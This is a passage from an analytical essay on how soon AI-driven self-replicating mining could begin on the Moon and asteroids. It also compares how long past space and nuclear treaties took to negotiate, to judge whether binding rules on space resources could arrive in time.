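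Agreeing on shares in advance would make it unnecessary to delay anyone. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* says that a serious delay may require more agreement among countries than is feasible, and proposes deciding beforehand how to allocate property and resolve disputes. A share might be a fraction of the revenue, a set of asteroids or a reserved half of a crater. Much of this discussion concerns the United States and China, and the *ForeWord* podcast considers a grand bargain between them. Such a deal could prevent a dangerous race but leave other countries, such as Botswana, with no share.

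Governments could also gain time by slowing AI down. *AI 2040* recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by ten years, a proposal that Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July. Space is not the plan's main purpose, but the delay would also give negotiators more time to agree on rules for the Moon. The plan has a supplement on space governance, which, according to a commenter on *AI 2040*, leaves some hard definitions for advanced AI to consider later.

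### Would early rules lock in mistakes?

Opponents of early rules can also appeal to rapid technological change. If technology is about to change beyond recognition, negotiators in 2026 know very little about the industry they would be regulating. They might block harmless mining or fail to cover the activity that matters most. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the last major space agreement has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. They give this as a reason to get the next one right, but it also suggests that any mistakes could last for decades. Moorhouse's *Space governance* (2022) lists avoiding premature lock-in of decisions among the field's goals.

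MacAskill and Moorhouse also respond to a related objection, that people should leave these questions to superintelligent advisers, who would write better rules. They agree for some problems but not for space, because by the time the advice arrives, one country may already control the resources and have no reason to follow it.

MacAskill responds to the fear of lock-in by proposing temporary commitments that postpone decisions. He says that people do not yet have the wisdom to know how to use space resources. Having no rule may be harder to reverse than a cap that expires in 2046, because later governments can allow more mining but cannot put mined ice back in a crater.

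This works well for a cap on extraction but poorly for permanent shares. If governments divided the asteroids among today's states in 2028, they would be making the sort of lasting decision that MacAskill wants to avoid. Temporary shares would be safer, but worth less to investors and to the countries that received them. A badly chosen cap would also hold mining back for years if mining turned out to be harmless and useful, and companies used to the cap might lobby to keep it.

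It is less clear that governments would accept any of this in time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, based partly on private correspondence with senior international officials. The UN principles due that year will not be binding. MacAskill thinks proposals like his could be popular if governments discussed them seriously. He suspects governments are not doing so because they consider very rapid expansion into space within 10 to 30 years extremely unlikely.

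Moorhouse has since agreed, in a *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, that binding treaties should not be expected to hold. He still thinks space governance is worth studying, partly because some policies do not depend on treaties. In one example from MacAskill's essay, a leading country, especially the United States, restricts its own companies and so sets a precedent. Congress could do that by amending the 2015 mining act, for example to limit how much of any one deposit a licensed company may take before other countries have agreed to more.

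## How soon after advanced AI large-scale extraction could begin

A cap on how much of a deposit one company may take would have constrained nobody in 2026, because no company had mined anything in space. When a cap would start to constrain anyone depends on when transformative AI arrives and how long machines then take to reach the Moon, start working there and multiply. If the machines take 50 years, governments have little reason to hurry, even if the AI arrives in 2030.

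### What people have extracted so far

Space agencies have brought back about 386 kilograms of rock and soil from the Moon. Apollo astronauts collected 382 kilograms of that by 1972 and Soviet and Chinese probes collected the rest, but nobody has dug up lunar ice. The largest asteroid sample, which NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft delivered in 2023, weighed about 120 grams. An instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover made 122 grams of oxygen from the Martian atmosphere, which is the closest anyone has come to running a processing plant on another world.

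Landing on the Moon is still unreliable. Only half of this century's uncrewed attempts, excluding deliberate crashes, have succeeded, according to Scientific American's *Inside NASA's 'very ambitious' moon base plan*. In his *Moon Base Announcement Speech*, NASA administrator Isaacman (2026) said that experience of working on the surface amounts to 80 hours of moonwalks, all more than half a century ago.

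### What the United States and China plan to land

In March 2026 NASA announced that it would build a base near the lunar south pole in three phases, for at least $30 billion (NASASpaceflight, 2026). The plan involves 79 launches and 73 landers by 2036. The first phase, up to 2028, would land only about 4 tonnes of cargo, according to Good Morning America. That phase would cost about $10 billion, or $2.5 million per kilogram of cargo if the cargo is assigned the phase's whole cost. New Space Economy reports that the payload would later rise to about 150 tonnes.

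| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Next polar mission | Griffin-1 lander, late 2026 | Chang'e-7, 2027 at the earliest |
| Crewed landing | Early 2028 | By 2030 |
| Base | Regular crews by 2032, permanent outpost by 2036 | Construction from 2031, with Russia |

Griffin-1 is bound for Nobile Crater, and four more commercial landers should follow in 2027, according to Jspace News' *Griffin-1 and the Moon landers lined up to launch next* (2026). The Artemis III crew will stay in low Earth orbit that year to test systems for later landings, according to NASA (2026). In 2028 Blue Origin is due to deliver a nuclear-powered rover called PROMISE for $94 million, according to Kommersant's *NASA анонсировала запуск планетохода с ядерным двигателем на Луну в 2028 году* (2026). The rover is part of a larger round of spending, which Dinner's *NASA unveils $10 billion in moon base contracts* (2026)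 puts at up to $10 billion in new contracts for launching and delivering cargo.

Private prospecting is much smaller in scale. GomSpace, a Danish satellite maker, has an €8 million contract to work on two satellites that would look for resources near the Moon, with delivery in late 2027, according to EconoTimes' *GomSpace Announces €8 Million Contract for Lunar Mission Phase*. None of these missions would mine commercially.

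Planned dates also tend to slip. In May 2026 Isaacman hoped to launch three Moon base missions before the end of the year, but in mid-November one of them, Griffin-1, still hadn't launched. NASA originally planned to land Artemis astronauts on the Moon in 2024. Kovac's *China delays ambitious Chang’e 7 moon mission until 2027* reports that China called off the launch of Chang'e-7 in August 2026, probably in part because of a typhoon.

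### From a capable AI to a working mine

Suppose transformative AI arrives in 2030 and a government asks it for a lunar mine that can build more of itself. The number of robots would not be the first obstacle. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and a first shipment to the Moon might need only a few. New robot factories take six to nine months to build in China with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries.

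Making robots that survive on the Moon would be harder. Temperatures range from about 120°C in sunlight to below −240°C in the shadowed craters. Ordinary lubricants fail in a vacuum, sharp dust gets into bearings and sensors, and low gravity gives a digging robot poor traction. Engineers would still want to test the best designs on the Moon after simulating them. If a reliable excavator needs five rounds of testing, and each round takes two years to build, launch and evaluate, the testing would take ten years. If AI and frequent launches cut each round to nine months, it would take less than four years.

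Launching enough equipment is the next difficulty. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) uses the rule of thumb that landing one kilogram near the lunar poles requires lifting about four into low Earth orbit. A 100-tonne starter factory would therefore need about 400 tonnes in orbit, or four flights of a rocket that carries 100 tonnes. SpaceX designed Starship to carry at least 100 tonnes, but as of May 2026 it had not reached orbit. The lunar landers that SpaceX and Blue Origin are building for astronauts would probably also have to refuel in orbit, using technology that nobody had developed by then. AI could improve the designs, but the companies would still need factories, launch pads and test flights.

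Advanced AI helps even less with prospecting, at least at first. Instruments in orbit have found signs of ice, but a mining company needs to know how deep it lies, how pure it is and how hard it is to dig. NASA's first phase is partly meant to get what The Space Review calls "ground truth" about sites near the pole. An AI could get more out of each measurement and choose better places to drill. But it could not have prevented the typhoon, and there is little new data to analyse until Chang'e-7 or another probe lands.

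A mine also needs much more power than anyone plans to supply. NASA's base would have a 20-kilowatt nuclear reactor, whereas a 1980 design for a 100-tonne lunar factory needed 1.7 megawatts, the output of 85 such reactors. Solar panels are lighter than reactors, and a factory could eventually make its own. The sunniest ridges near the poles might get enough light to work about 70% of the time, compared with 40% nearer the equator. But the ice lies in craters that get no sunlight, so operators would have to bring power down from the rim or haul icy soil up to it.

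Much of the processing is familiar chemistry, such as heating icy soil to release water or passing current through molten minerals to separate metal from oxygen. By the time Metzger and colleagues wrote, NASA had tested basic oxygen production outdoors in Hawaii, and most of the other processes were already used in industry on Earth. AI could considerably speed up adapting them for space, since engineers can do many of the experiments in vacuum chambers, though they can't easily reproduce low gravity, vacuum and lunar dust together for months at a time.

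The last step is to make new equipment from lunar material, which would let the industry grow with far fewer flights. An industry with a million tonnes of equipment would need 40,000 of those 100-tonne flights if rockets had to deliver every machine, but might need only four if the machines could copy themselves.

### The self-replicating factory of 1980

In 1979 a NASA working group studied how 100 tonnes of machinery on the Moon could make a million tonnes of solar cells. The group found that this would take 6,000 years if the machinery made only solar cells, but less than 20 if it first made more machinery, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004).

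One set of machinery that takes 6,000 years to make a million tonnes of solar cells produces about 167 tonnes a year. If the machinery first doubles every year for ten years, there will be 1,024 sets, which together can make the million tonnes in about six more years.

The following year, a summer study turned the idea into a design, published in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, eds., 1982). Robots would pave a circular site by melting lunar soil into slabs, then strip-mine the ground around it. A chemical section would separate the soil into useful elements, a second section would turn these into parts, and a third would assemble the parts into machines. The factory would start 120 metres across, under a roof of solar cells, and spread outward.

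Its designers paid particular attention to *closure*, meaning how completely a factory can supply its own materials, parts and assembly. They aimed for full closure in materials, parts and energy, and included a 7-tonne plant to make computer chips.

The one-year copying time is the study's weak point. Freitas and Merkle explain that the designers assumed it, partly because earlier studies and public statements had used similar figures. Nobody had calculated it from the speed of actual machines. NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, said in 1979 that the necessary development might take about a decade, but the agency did not fund the project after he left, and nobody has built such a factory.

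That record is a reason to be cautious about new dates. It is weaker evidence against the idea itself, because the design needed software that could run and repair a factory without people, which was far beyond the computers of 1980.

### A lunar industry that starts small

Metzger and colleagues, all then at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, published a cheaper plan in 2013. Their first shipment weighs 7.7 tonnes and cannot copy itself. It contains nine kinds of equipment, including excavators, a metal refinery, 3D printers and three humanoid robots, which people on Earth would control at first. This equipment makes a second generation of machines that is cruder and two and a half times as heavy, because the local alloys are poor. Each later generation is more capable than the last.

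Earth supplies the electronics at first, but the plan is for lunar factories to make 90% of them by the third generation and all of them by the sixth. With a new generation every two years, the model gives these results:

| | Full manufacturing speed | Half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Total mass landed from Earth | 41 tonnes | 12 tonnes |
| Equipment on the Moon at the end | Up to 40,000 tonnes | 156 tonnes |
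| Humanoid robots at the end | Up to 100,000 | 60 |

Halving the speed shrinks the final industry by a factor of more than 250, because the loss compounds with every generation. When less sunlight cuts the working time from 70% to 40%, growth drops by more than a factor of ten, which is one reason the sunny polar ridges are so valuable.

The model is also sensitive to how fast the printers work. Its main cases assume half a kilogram of parts an hour, but commercial printers at the time managed 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms. At that speed, a generation could take ten years instead of two. To speed up production, Metzger and colleagues propose using the printers to make moulds and then casting the parts. They describe their assessment as very rough, and it leaves out the cost of developing the technology and paying the people who control the robots.

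Chips are a harder problem. Electronics make up about 5% of the first shipment's mass. If an industry grew to a million tonnes and still imported that 5%, it would need 50,000 tonnes from Earth, or about 2,000 flights at an average of 25 tonnes per flight. Half of those flights would fall within the last doubling, so a doubling time of three months would require about 11 flights a day during that period. An industry that cannot make its own chips could still become large, but probably not that quickly.

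Their assumption that robots would learn like mice by 2030 and reason like people by 2050 now looks too cautious. AI is well ahead of that schedule in reasoning, though less clearly in handling objects. If an AI on the Moon could supervise the machines, the project would not need a growing workforce of remote operators working with a signal delay of two and a half seconds.

### How long 13 doublings would take

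A simple calculation makes it easier to compare forecasts. Growing from 100 tonnes of equipment to one million is a factor of 10,000, and log₂(10,000) is about 13.3. The total wait is therefore:

delay before the first factory works + 13.3 × doubling time

The table shows the result for a first factory, or *seed*, that starts copying itself at the beginning of 2035 or 2045.

| Doubling time | Basis | Growth period | Seed works in 2035 | Seed works in 2045 |
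|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Very fast case | 3.3 years | 2038 | 2048 |
| 7.6 months | Tripling every year, as Metzger and colleagues assume for later growth | 8.4 years | 2043 | 2053 |
| 1 year | The 1980 study | 13.3 years | 2048 | 2058 |
| 2 years | Slower self-copying | 26.6 years | 2061 | 2071 |
| 5 years | Frequent breakdowns and imports | 66 years | 2101 | 2111 |

The size of the seed matters little compared with the doubling time. Landing 10 tonnes instead of 100 adds 3.3 doublings, which take less than a year at the fastest rate in the table. Lengthening the doubling time from one year to two adds more than 13 years.

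A real industry would not grow at a constant rate. Suppose that the first three doublings take three years each while the robots and processes improve, and the remaining 10.3 take six months each. The total is about 14 years, but the industry has only 800 tonnes of equipment after the first nine. Governments could reasonably conclude during most of those nine years that little was happening.

### Why growth might be fast

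Part of the case that large-scale extraction could begin soon is that the economy on Earth could grow quickly. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, asks how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. He starts with US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, together with the buildings and equipment each one used. Labour is the main limit today, since a new factory can't run without workers. If factories could also make machines to do the workers' jobs, owners could put most of the output into building more factories.

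On that basis, and assuming no new technology, he finds that physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. The first doubling of total output would take several years because very few robots and automated factories exist to begin with.

Binder also argues that a few hard-to-automate tasks need not hold everything up. If humans still had to do one task in 20, workers released from the other 19 could take it over, and output could grow about twentyfold before labour ran short again.

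An expansion of this kind would help a lunar industry even if machines were hard to replicate on the Moon. With far more rockets, a government could land a 10,000-tonne seed in 400 flights, and the industry would then need only 6.6 doublings to reach a million tonnes. Engineers could also send many designs at once and accept that most would fail.

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case that the economy could come to double every week, and which natural resources might limit that growth. They describe three phases: AI directs human workers, then machines copy themselves, and finally factories build things with atomic precision. The first phase needs no advanced robots, so AI could help people build rockets and landers faster quite early. If self-copying equipment in space doubled every week, an initial 100 tonnes would grow to a million in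 about three months, so nearly all the wait would be for the first working equipment.

### Why it might take decades

Binder's one-year doubling time is for a whole economy, with roads, ports, suppliers and a breathable atmosphere, and does not easily apply to nine kinds of machines on the Moon. A factory in Ohio that needs a new valve can order one, but a lunar factory has to make it, wait for a rocket or stop. The Moon also has no fossil fuels, and Binder estimates that an economy without them would take closer to two years than one to double.

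Designs for self-replicating machines on the Moon have not removed these dependencies. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations*, a 2023 paper on building habitats with robots, notes that the lunar examples still need regular supplies from Earth and, at first, remote control. Even small gaps matter when growth compounds, because the part that takes longest to make or import limits how fast everything else can grow.

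Weak demand could delay mining for longer than engineering does, because a lunar mine has to compete with supplies from Earth. If reaching low orbit costs $2,000 a kilogram, then by the four-to-one rule, launching water to the Moon costs about $8,000 a kilogram. A company that can extract lunar ice for less can sell it at a profit. But the progress in AI that makes mining easier could also make rockets much cheaper. If reaching orbit cost $100 a kilogram, launching water to the Moon would cost about $400 a kilogram, which would lower the price a miner could charge.

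Selling metals to Earth looks harder still. Binder argues that shortages would not stop growth, because mining is only about 1% of output and Earth has enough minerals for a far larger economy. For the same reasons, an automated economy might double several times before it needed anything from the Moon.

Investors would also have to be patient. A company that pays 10% a year for its capital must turn $1 billion into $6.7 billion if it earns nothing for 20 years. *NPV cost benefit analysis of self replication* concludes that self-copying machines will struggle to attract capital, although it suggests that useful spin-offs along the way could make a business case.

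These are good arguments against a commercial rush, but governments also spend for reasons other than profit, as NASA is doing with its $30 billion base. Raphael Roettgen, a space investor, told Scientific American that people need a lasting economic reason to go, but that the United States and its allies are unlikely to leave the Moon to China. A government that feared a rival's lasting industrial lead might fund a seed long before anyone wanted to buy its products.

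If transformative AI arrives in 2030, a seed could plausibly start working between 2035 and 2045, with equipment then doubling every one to two years. The total would reach a million tonnes between the late 2040s and the early 2070s. Reaching that total before 2040 would require a very quick first seed, followed by growth several times faster than Binder's estimate for Earth. This is not impossible, since an AI able to do most engineering might find much better designs than any so far.

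### The best craters could fill up much earlier

Competition for good sites could begin with far less than a million tonnes of equipment. Suppose the best ice in a crater 2 kilometres wide is in the top metre of soil across one tenth of the crater floor. That is about 500,000 tonnes of soil. A 100-kilogram robot that digs 20 kilograms an hour, 70% of the time, moves about 120 tonnes a year. A thousand of them, weighing 100 tonnes in total, could dig up the whole patch in about four years.

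A fleet that began at 10 tonnes would reach that size after 3.3 doublings. If the fleet doubled every year, the second company at the crater might have about three years from noticing the first robots until the fleet could clear the patch.

The most useful places have ice in permanent shadow close to a sunlit ridge, and the two leading powers, China and the United States, are looking at the same ones. China's Chang'e-7 is to search for ice in Shackleton Crater, which is 21 kilometres across and lies beside the south pole. NASA chose the nearby Shackleton Connecting Ridge for its first Moon base mission. The manager of NASA's programme imagines a base covering "hundreds of square miles", according to Live Science's *NASA administrator hails 'Golden Age' of lunar exploration*. By comparison, Shackleton covers about 134 square miles. Equipment would be spread thinly over such a base, but landing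 pads, cables and safety zones could make the land between them hard for anybody else to use.

Nobody knows how scarce the good sites are. Latecomers can go elsewhere if probes find usable ice in dozens of craters, but if there are only three or four, even small operations will interfere with one another. Metzger and colleagues already treat polar ice as limited and want industry to move to the asteroids as soon as it can.

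Scientists also want to study the same area. Aaron Boley, an astronomer who co-directs the Outer Space Institute, told Scientific American that the polar region holds a record of the early Earth and that people get only one chance to explore it undisturbed. A few prospecting robots could damage that record even if they extracted nothing worth selling.

If the United States and China keep to their plans, their crews will be building near the Moon's south pole in the early 2030s. The two countries could disagree over a ridge or a patch of ice by then, even if transformative AI is still decades away.

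## How long states take to make binding rules

If Chinese and American crews begin building near the Moon's south pole in the early 2030s, governments have perhaps five years to agree on binding rules first. Writing a treaty has sometimes taken states five months and sometimes nearly two decades.

### Seven agreements and their dates

The table covers five treaties and two non-binding UN texts on space. The Partial Test Ban forbids nuclear test explosions everywhere except underground. The Rescue Agreement requires states to help astronauts in distress and send them home. The 1986 convention requires governments to warn others of a nuclear accident that could spread radiation across borders. The high seas treaty protects marine life outside national waters.

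| Agreement | Talks began | Text agreed | In force | Time to agree | From text to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN declaration on space (non-binding) | 1962 | 13 December 1963 | Never | 1 to 2 years | – |
| Partial Test Ban | October 1958 | 25 July 1963 | 10 October 1963 | 4 years 9 months | 2.5 months |
| Outer Space Treaty | 12 July 1966 | 19 December 1966 | 10 October 1967 | 5 months | 10 months |
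| Rescue Agreement | 1962 | December 1967 | December 1968 | 5 to 6 years | 1 year |
| Nuclear accident notification | After 26 April 1986 | 26 September 1986 | 27 October 1986 | At most 5 months | 1 month |
| High seas biodiversity | 2018 | 19 June 2023 | 17 January 2026 | About 5 years | 2 years 7 months |
| Space sustainability guidelines (non-binding) | 2010 | June 2019 | Never | 9 years | – |

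These durations depend heavily on the starting date. Dembling (1997), who was in the American delegation, writes in *Negotiating Issues in Forming the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space* that formal talks on that treaty began on 12 July 1966, when the Legal Subcommittee met in Geneva. But UN members had already debated many of the same principles in 1962 and 1963, and counting from 1962 gives nearly five years. The gap is wider for the high seas treaty. Ackerson, in *Governing the Unowned Ocean*, counts a little over five years of negotiations, while IISD's *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force* gives nearly two decades.

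If the main governments wanted a new treaty on space resources, it could take about as long as the shorter counts. By 2028, delegations will have had the subject on their agenda for over a decade and a draft to debate for three years. The longer counts better fit subjects with no earlier discussion or draft.

### What the fast talks had in common

The Soviet Union and the United States decided the pace of the Rescue Agreement. COPUOS members worked on it from 1962, according to UNOOSA's *Agreement on the Rescue of Astronauts*. For a long time the Soviet Union insisted on an exception for spacecraft that carried spying equipment, which stalled the text. In 1967 a Soviet cosmonaut and three American astronauts died in accidents, and the head of the Soviet delegation cited the deaths in *Pravda* as a reason for urgency. The two powers then wrote a draft in private, and the General Assembly approved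 it at the very end of that year's session. *A New Chapter of Space Law* (1968) calls it a bilateral draft that was "rushed through the multilateral arena".

States negotiated the Outer Space Treaty quickly, partly because they had already agreed on much of it. Its first three articles largely repeat the opening paragraphs of the 1963 declaration. The main dispute was whether the treaty should cover all of outer space, as the Soviet Union wanted, or only celestial bodies, as the United States wanted. The United States accepted the wider scope, and in return the Soviet delegate offered to consider American provisions on free access and scientific reporting.

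Delegations also left a lot out. Dembling records that they wanted "maximum results in a minimum time", so they covered liability and the return of astronauts in two general articles and postponed the details. They barely debated Article II, the ban on appropriation. That saved time in 1966, but it is also why lawyers still disagree about who owns extracted ice. A treaty on space resources could not skip this question, because it would be the treaty's main subject.

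Delegations negotiated the Outer Space Treaty in 1966 to meet a deadline rather than in response to a disaster. Both superpowers were preparing to land people on the Moon, and delegations wanted rules before either did. Seven years earlier, a UN committee had decided that celestial bodies needed no priority because their exploration was "not likely in the near future". In 2026, many governments take roughly the same view of large-scale mining. The 1966 delegations changed their minds when two countries had visible Moon programmes, which is some reason to doubt that forecasts about AI alone will change governments' minds about mining.

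A shock, the Cuban missile crisis, played a larger part in the Partial Test Ban. Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* describes how American, British and Soviet negotiators were stuck for years on inspections, which Moscow saw as a cover for espionage. In September 1961 President Kennedy and the British prime minister proposed banning only tests in the atmosphere, which other countries could detect without inspectors, but the Soviet Union refused. After the crisis in October 1962, both superpowers wanted to reduce tensions. In July 1963 the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, accepted a ban that left out underground tests, and negotiators finished the text in 10 days.

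Those 10 days followed nearly five years of argument. *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* gives some of the credit to that discussion, which had clarified each side's views and reduced their disagreements. Moscow could have accepted a ban much like the final one 22 months earlier, so drafting caused little of the delay.

The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) took even less time. Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted it at a three-day special session, exactly five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. It needed the consent of only three states to enter into force, and three consented on the day it opened for signature. Its obligations were also fairly light, since a government that must warn its neighbours of an accident gives up no reactor, territory or income.

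Even a treaty on a narrow subject can take a long time. The Registration Convention, under which states report the objects they launch, covers little more than record-keeping. The Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements* traces it back to at least 1961, but nobody had a strong reason to hurry, and it entered into force only in 1976.

### Nine years for a text that binds nobody

The space sustainability guidelines are the best evidence of how COPUOS has worked this century. They are voluntary and cover subjects such as safe operations and national regulation of spacecraft. The working group began in 2010, and the committee adopted 21 guidelines in June 2019, when it had 92 members, according to the United Nations Information Service (2019).

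*Implementing the Long-Term Sustainability Guidelines* explains that some countries with new space programmes resisted at first. They suspected the leading space nations were using environmental concerns to keep newcomers out, or thought debris was a problem for the countries that had made it. Supporters needed several years to persuade them that the subject mattered. The working group agreed on a first set of guidelines in 2016 and more in 2018, but then could not agree on its final report, according to UNOOSA's *Long-term Sustainability of Outer Space Activities*.

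Russia accepted the text only at the last minute. Robin Frank, writing a week later, thought it had helped that the United States and others agreed to continue a working group for five more years. The principles on space resources could be adopted in the same way, with a reluctant government accepting a weak text in exchange for more talks. That would help the space resources working group meet its 2027 deadline, or miss it by less, but it would not commit any government to negotiating a treaty.

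### The negotiations that are missing from the table

A list of finished agreements leaves out failed attempts, including one in the test ban talks. In 1958 the three powers set out to negotiate a comprehensive ban that included underground tests, but after almost five years they had not agreed on one. Underground testing continued for about three more decades.

States completed a comprehensive treaty banning nuclear tests in 1996, but 30 years later it is still not in force because 44 named countries must ratify it first, and several, including the United States and China, have not. Kimball and Boese say the partial ban of 1963 made the comprehensive one harder to get, because it removed the radioactive fallout that had angered the public. A quick treaty on lunar safety could similarly make an agreement on shared benefits harder to get, if governments felt that they had dealt with the Moon.

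Averages taken from successful talks are therefore too optimistic. If half of all attempts fail, the typical attempt may never finish, however quickly the others did. The table also mixes cases that differ in almost every respect, so it can suggest a range of durations for a new treaty but not how likely each one is.

### A treaty that starts in mid-2028

Suppose that COPUOS finishes its principles and states agree in mid-2028 to negotiate a binding treaty. This is optimistic, because the United States opposes such a treaty. If the United States changed its position only after a new president took office in January 2029, every date below would be at least six months later.

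| Pace | Model | Text agreed | First parties bound | Main mining states bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Outer Space Treaty | December 2028 | October 2029 | October 2029 |
| Middle | High seas treaty conference | Late 2033 | Mid-2036 | Late 2036 |
| Slow | Sustainability guidelines, then ratification as for the high seas | Mid-2037 | Early 2040 | 2040 at the earliest, perhaps never |

At the Moon Agreement's 14-year pace, the treaty would bind its first parties in 2042.

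The fast date looks very unlikely. A draft would exist, as in 1966, but COPUOS now has 110 members, up from 28 then, and the subject is broad and involves money, which the first space treaties hardly did. The middle date seems plausible for a treaty on notice, consultation and distances between mines, if the space powers want one. A treaty that also decided ownership and divided the proceeds would probably be slow, since even voluntary guidelines took COPUOS nine years.

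At the middle pace, binding rules would take effect a few years after crews start building at the south pole, but they might still come in time for large-scale mining. If transformative AI arrives in 2030 and the first self-copying factory starts work between 2035 and 2045, the treaty would take effect near the start of that period. At the slow pace, the best craters could have no binding rules for the first five years that such factories are multiplying.

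States might agree sooner after an accident. If exhaust from a cargo lander killed an astronaut at a neighbouring base, governments could probably agree within months on a duty to announce landings, much as they did on nuclear accidents. But using up a deposit causes no sudden, visible damage, and it may become public only when a rival's probe finds dry soil. A shock is therefore more likely to produce safety rules than limits on extraction, and any limits it did produce would come too late to protect ice already extracted.

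### Which countries have to ratify

The last column of the projection matters most because a treaty can enter into force without binding anyone who mines. *The Moon Treaty Enters Into Force* lists the five countries whose ratifications brought the Moon Agreement into effect: Austria, Chile, the Netherlands, the Philippines and Uruguay.

Negotiators can set a stricter condition for a treaty to take effect. The Outer Space Treaty needed only five ratifications, but they had to include the American, British and Soviet ones. A space resources treaty could require ratification by all five countries that have landed working spacecraft on the Moon. If each had an 80% chance of ratifying within three years, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all five would do so would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 90% each, it would be 59%. In practice the decisions would be linked, because neither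 China nor the United States would be likely to accept limits that the other had refused.

Requiring all five governments to join before the treaty takes effect protects each from being the only one bound, but it also lets any one of them block the treaty. A similar requirement has kept the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty from taking effect. One compromise is for the treaty to take effect once any three of the five have joined, but for its limits on extraction to start only when the other two join.

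The United States is the hardest case. Its Senate must approve a treaty by two-thirds, so 34 of the 100 senators can block one. The Senate can act quickly when a president campaigns for a treaty, as when it approved the Partial Test Ban by 80 votes to 19 within two months of signature. But the law of the sea convention has gone more than 30 years without Senate approval. The table's middle pace is based on the assumption that the main states would join within three years, as most did after the 1994 seabed agreement.

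States can shorten the wait by applying a treaty provisionally before they ratify it. They did this with the 1994 agreement, which formally entered into force in 1996. Provisional application could let willing governments start following the rules a year or two sooner, though a legislature might object to obligations it had not approved.

### An agreement between Washington and Beijing

The Rescue Agreement suggests a quicker route. The United States and China could write a text privately, apply it between themselves, and then offer it to COPUOS. They are the two governments planning crewed bases near the same ridge, so even a two-party agreement would cover the most likely early conflict.

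The United States and China took a small step of this kind on AI in September 2026. After a summit in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed the dialogue and the channel, and said the next round would be in November.

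This precedent is limited because the two governments agreed only to talk, and neither accepted any restriction on what it may build. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Limits of Trump and Xi’s Photo-Op Summit* (2026), David Sacks, a specialist on US-China relations, judged that the leaders had made no progress in regulating AI. The agreement still indicates that they can set up a channel for dangerous incidents while competing hard over the same technology. A similar channel for lunar landings would be easier to define, because both sides know what a landing is.

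A binding deal could go a little further by requiring a minimum distance between operations and, say, 90 days' notice before digging. It might take one or two years if the American and Chinese leaders both wanted it. An American president could probably conclude it as an executive agreement, which does not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate but is easier for a later president to leave. Congress has restricted NASA's bilateral work with China since 2011, so the agency might need special permission to help carry out the deal.

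Such a deal would skip most of the multilateral bargaining and the wait for dozens of ratifications, but it would not bind Russia, India or a company with a licence from Luxembourg. It would not need to settle who owns extracted ice, which makes it easier to reach but leaves that dispute unresolved. Bringing it to COPUOS would be harder than in 1967 because many of the newer members want a say in the text. Some would suspect, perhaps rightly, that the two powers had divided the best sites between them, since governments that can agree on distances can also agree on who gets which crater.

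### Voting instead of consensus

Even the chair of the working group has asked whether consensus still works, in the lecture *It's a Complicated Extraterrestrial World Out There* (Freeland, 2025), though the abstract gives no answer. COPUOS would find it hard to give up consensus, since a government that benefits from having a veto could object to the change. Supporters of a treaty could bypass the committee by asking the General Assembly, which can decide by vote, to convene a separate conference.

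States can finish a treaty years sooner if they adopt it by vote instead of waiting for consensus. In 2017, states that wanted to ban nuclear weapons negotiated a treaty between late March and early July, and 122 of them voted for it. It entered into force in January 2021. No country with nuclear weapons took part in the talks or has joined since, so the treaty binds only countries without them.

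In 1982 the General Assembly adopted non-binding principles on television broadcasting by satellite, by 107 votes to 13. Developing countries won the vote, but the opponents included the United States, Japan, Britain and West Germany, which had much of the relevant technology.

A vote on space resources would help if the holdouts were countries that could not mine anyway, or if a government objected for reasons unrelated to the Moon. It would not solve the problem of American opposition. Even if a majority wrote Indonesia's licensing authority into a treaty by 2030, an American company would still need only an American licence. Members could refuse to buy resources the authority had not licensed, as with seabed minerals, but that would matter little while the main customers for lunar propellant were non-members' space agencies.

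### Could AI speed up the diplomats?

Some experiments suggest that AI can help people agree. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published results from the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator. People in Britain wrote down their views on divisive political questions, and the system drafted a statement for each small group, then revised it after criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. In 2022 Meta's Cicero, which played the negotiation board game Diplomacy online, scored in the top 10% of people who played more than one game.

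Both systems are far weaker than the models of 2026, so the results probably understate what AI could now do with a draft full of square brackets. It could compare thousands of combinations of wording overnight and find the few that no delegation had ruled out. It could provide language interpretation for the informal meetings at low cost. Small countries could use it to analyse proposals that only large foreign ministries now have the staff to study.

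But the people in these experiments could accept a statement or a move on their own authority. A delegate usually needs instructions from their capital, where the foreign ministry may first have to settle a dispute with the space agency and the mining companies' lawyers. An AI mediator would also work best if governments told it their real limits, but they have reasons to exaggerate them, and Chinese and American delegations may not want to confide in each other's models.

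As a rough illustration, suppose a treaty takes eight years: two for drafting and exploring compromises, three for governments to change their positions, and three for ratification. If AI made the drafting ten times as fast and nothing else changed, the treaty would still take 6.2 years. Cutting the total to four years would also require governments to change their positions and ratify in less than two-thirds of the time assumed here.

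AI could affect that part too, though less predictably. A government that trusted a model's forecast of who would reach the good craters first might have reason to agree to rules early, but it might decide to wait if the forecast was that its own companies would get there first.

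## Whether non-binding rules would hold once extraction pays

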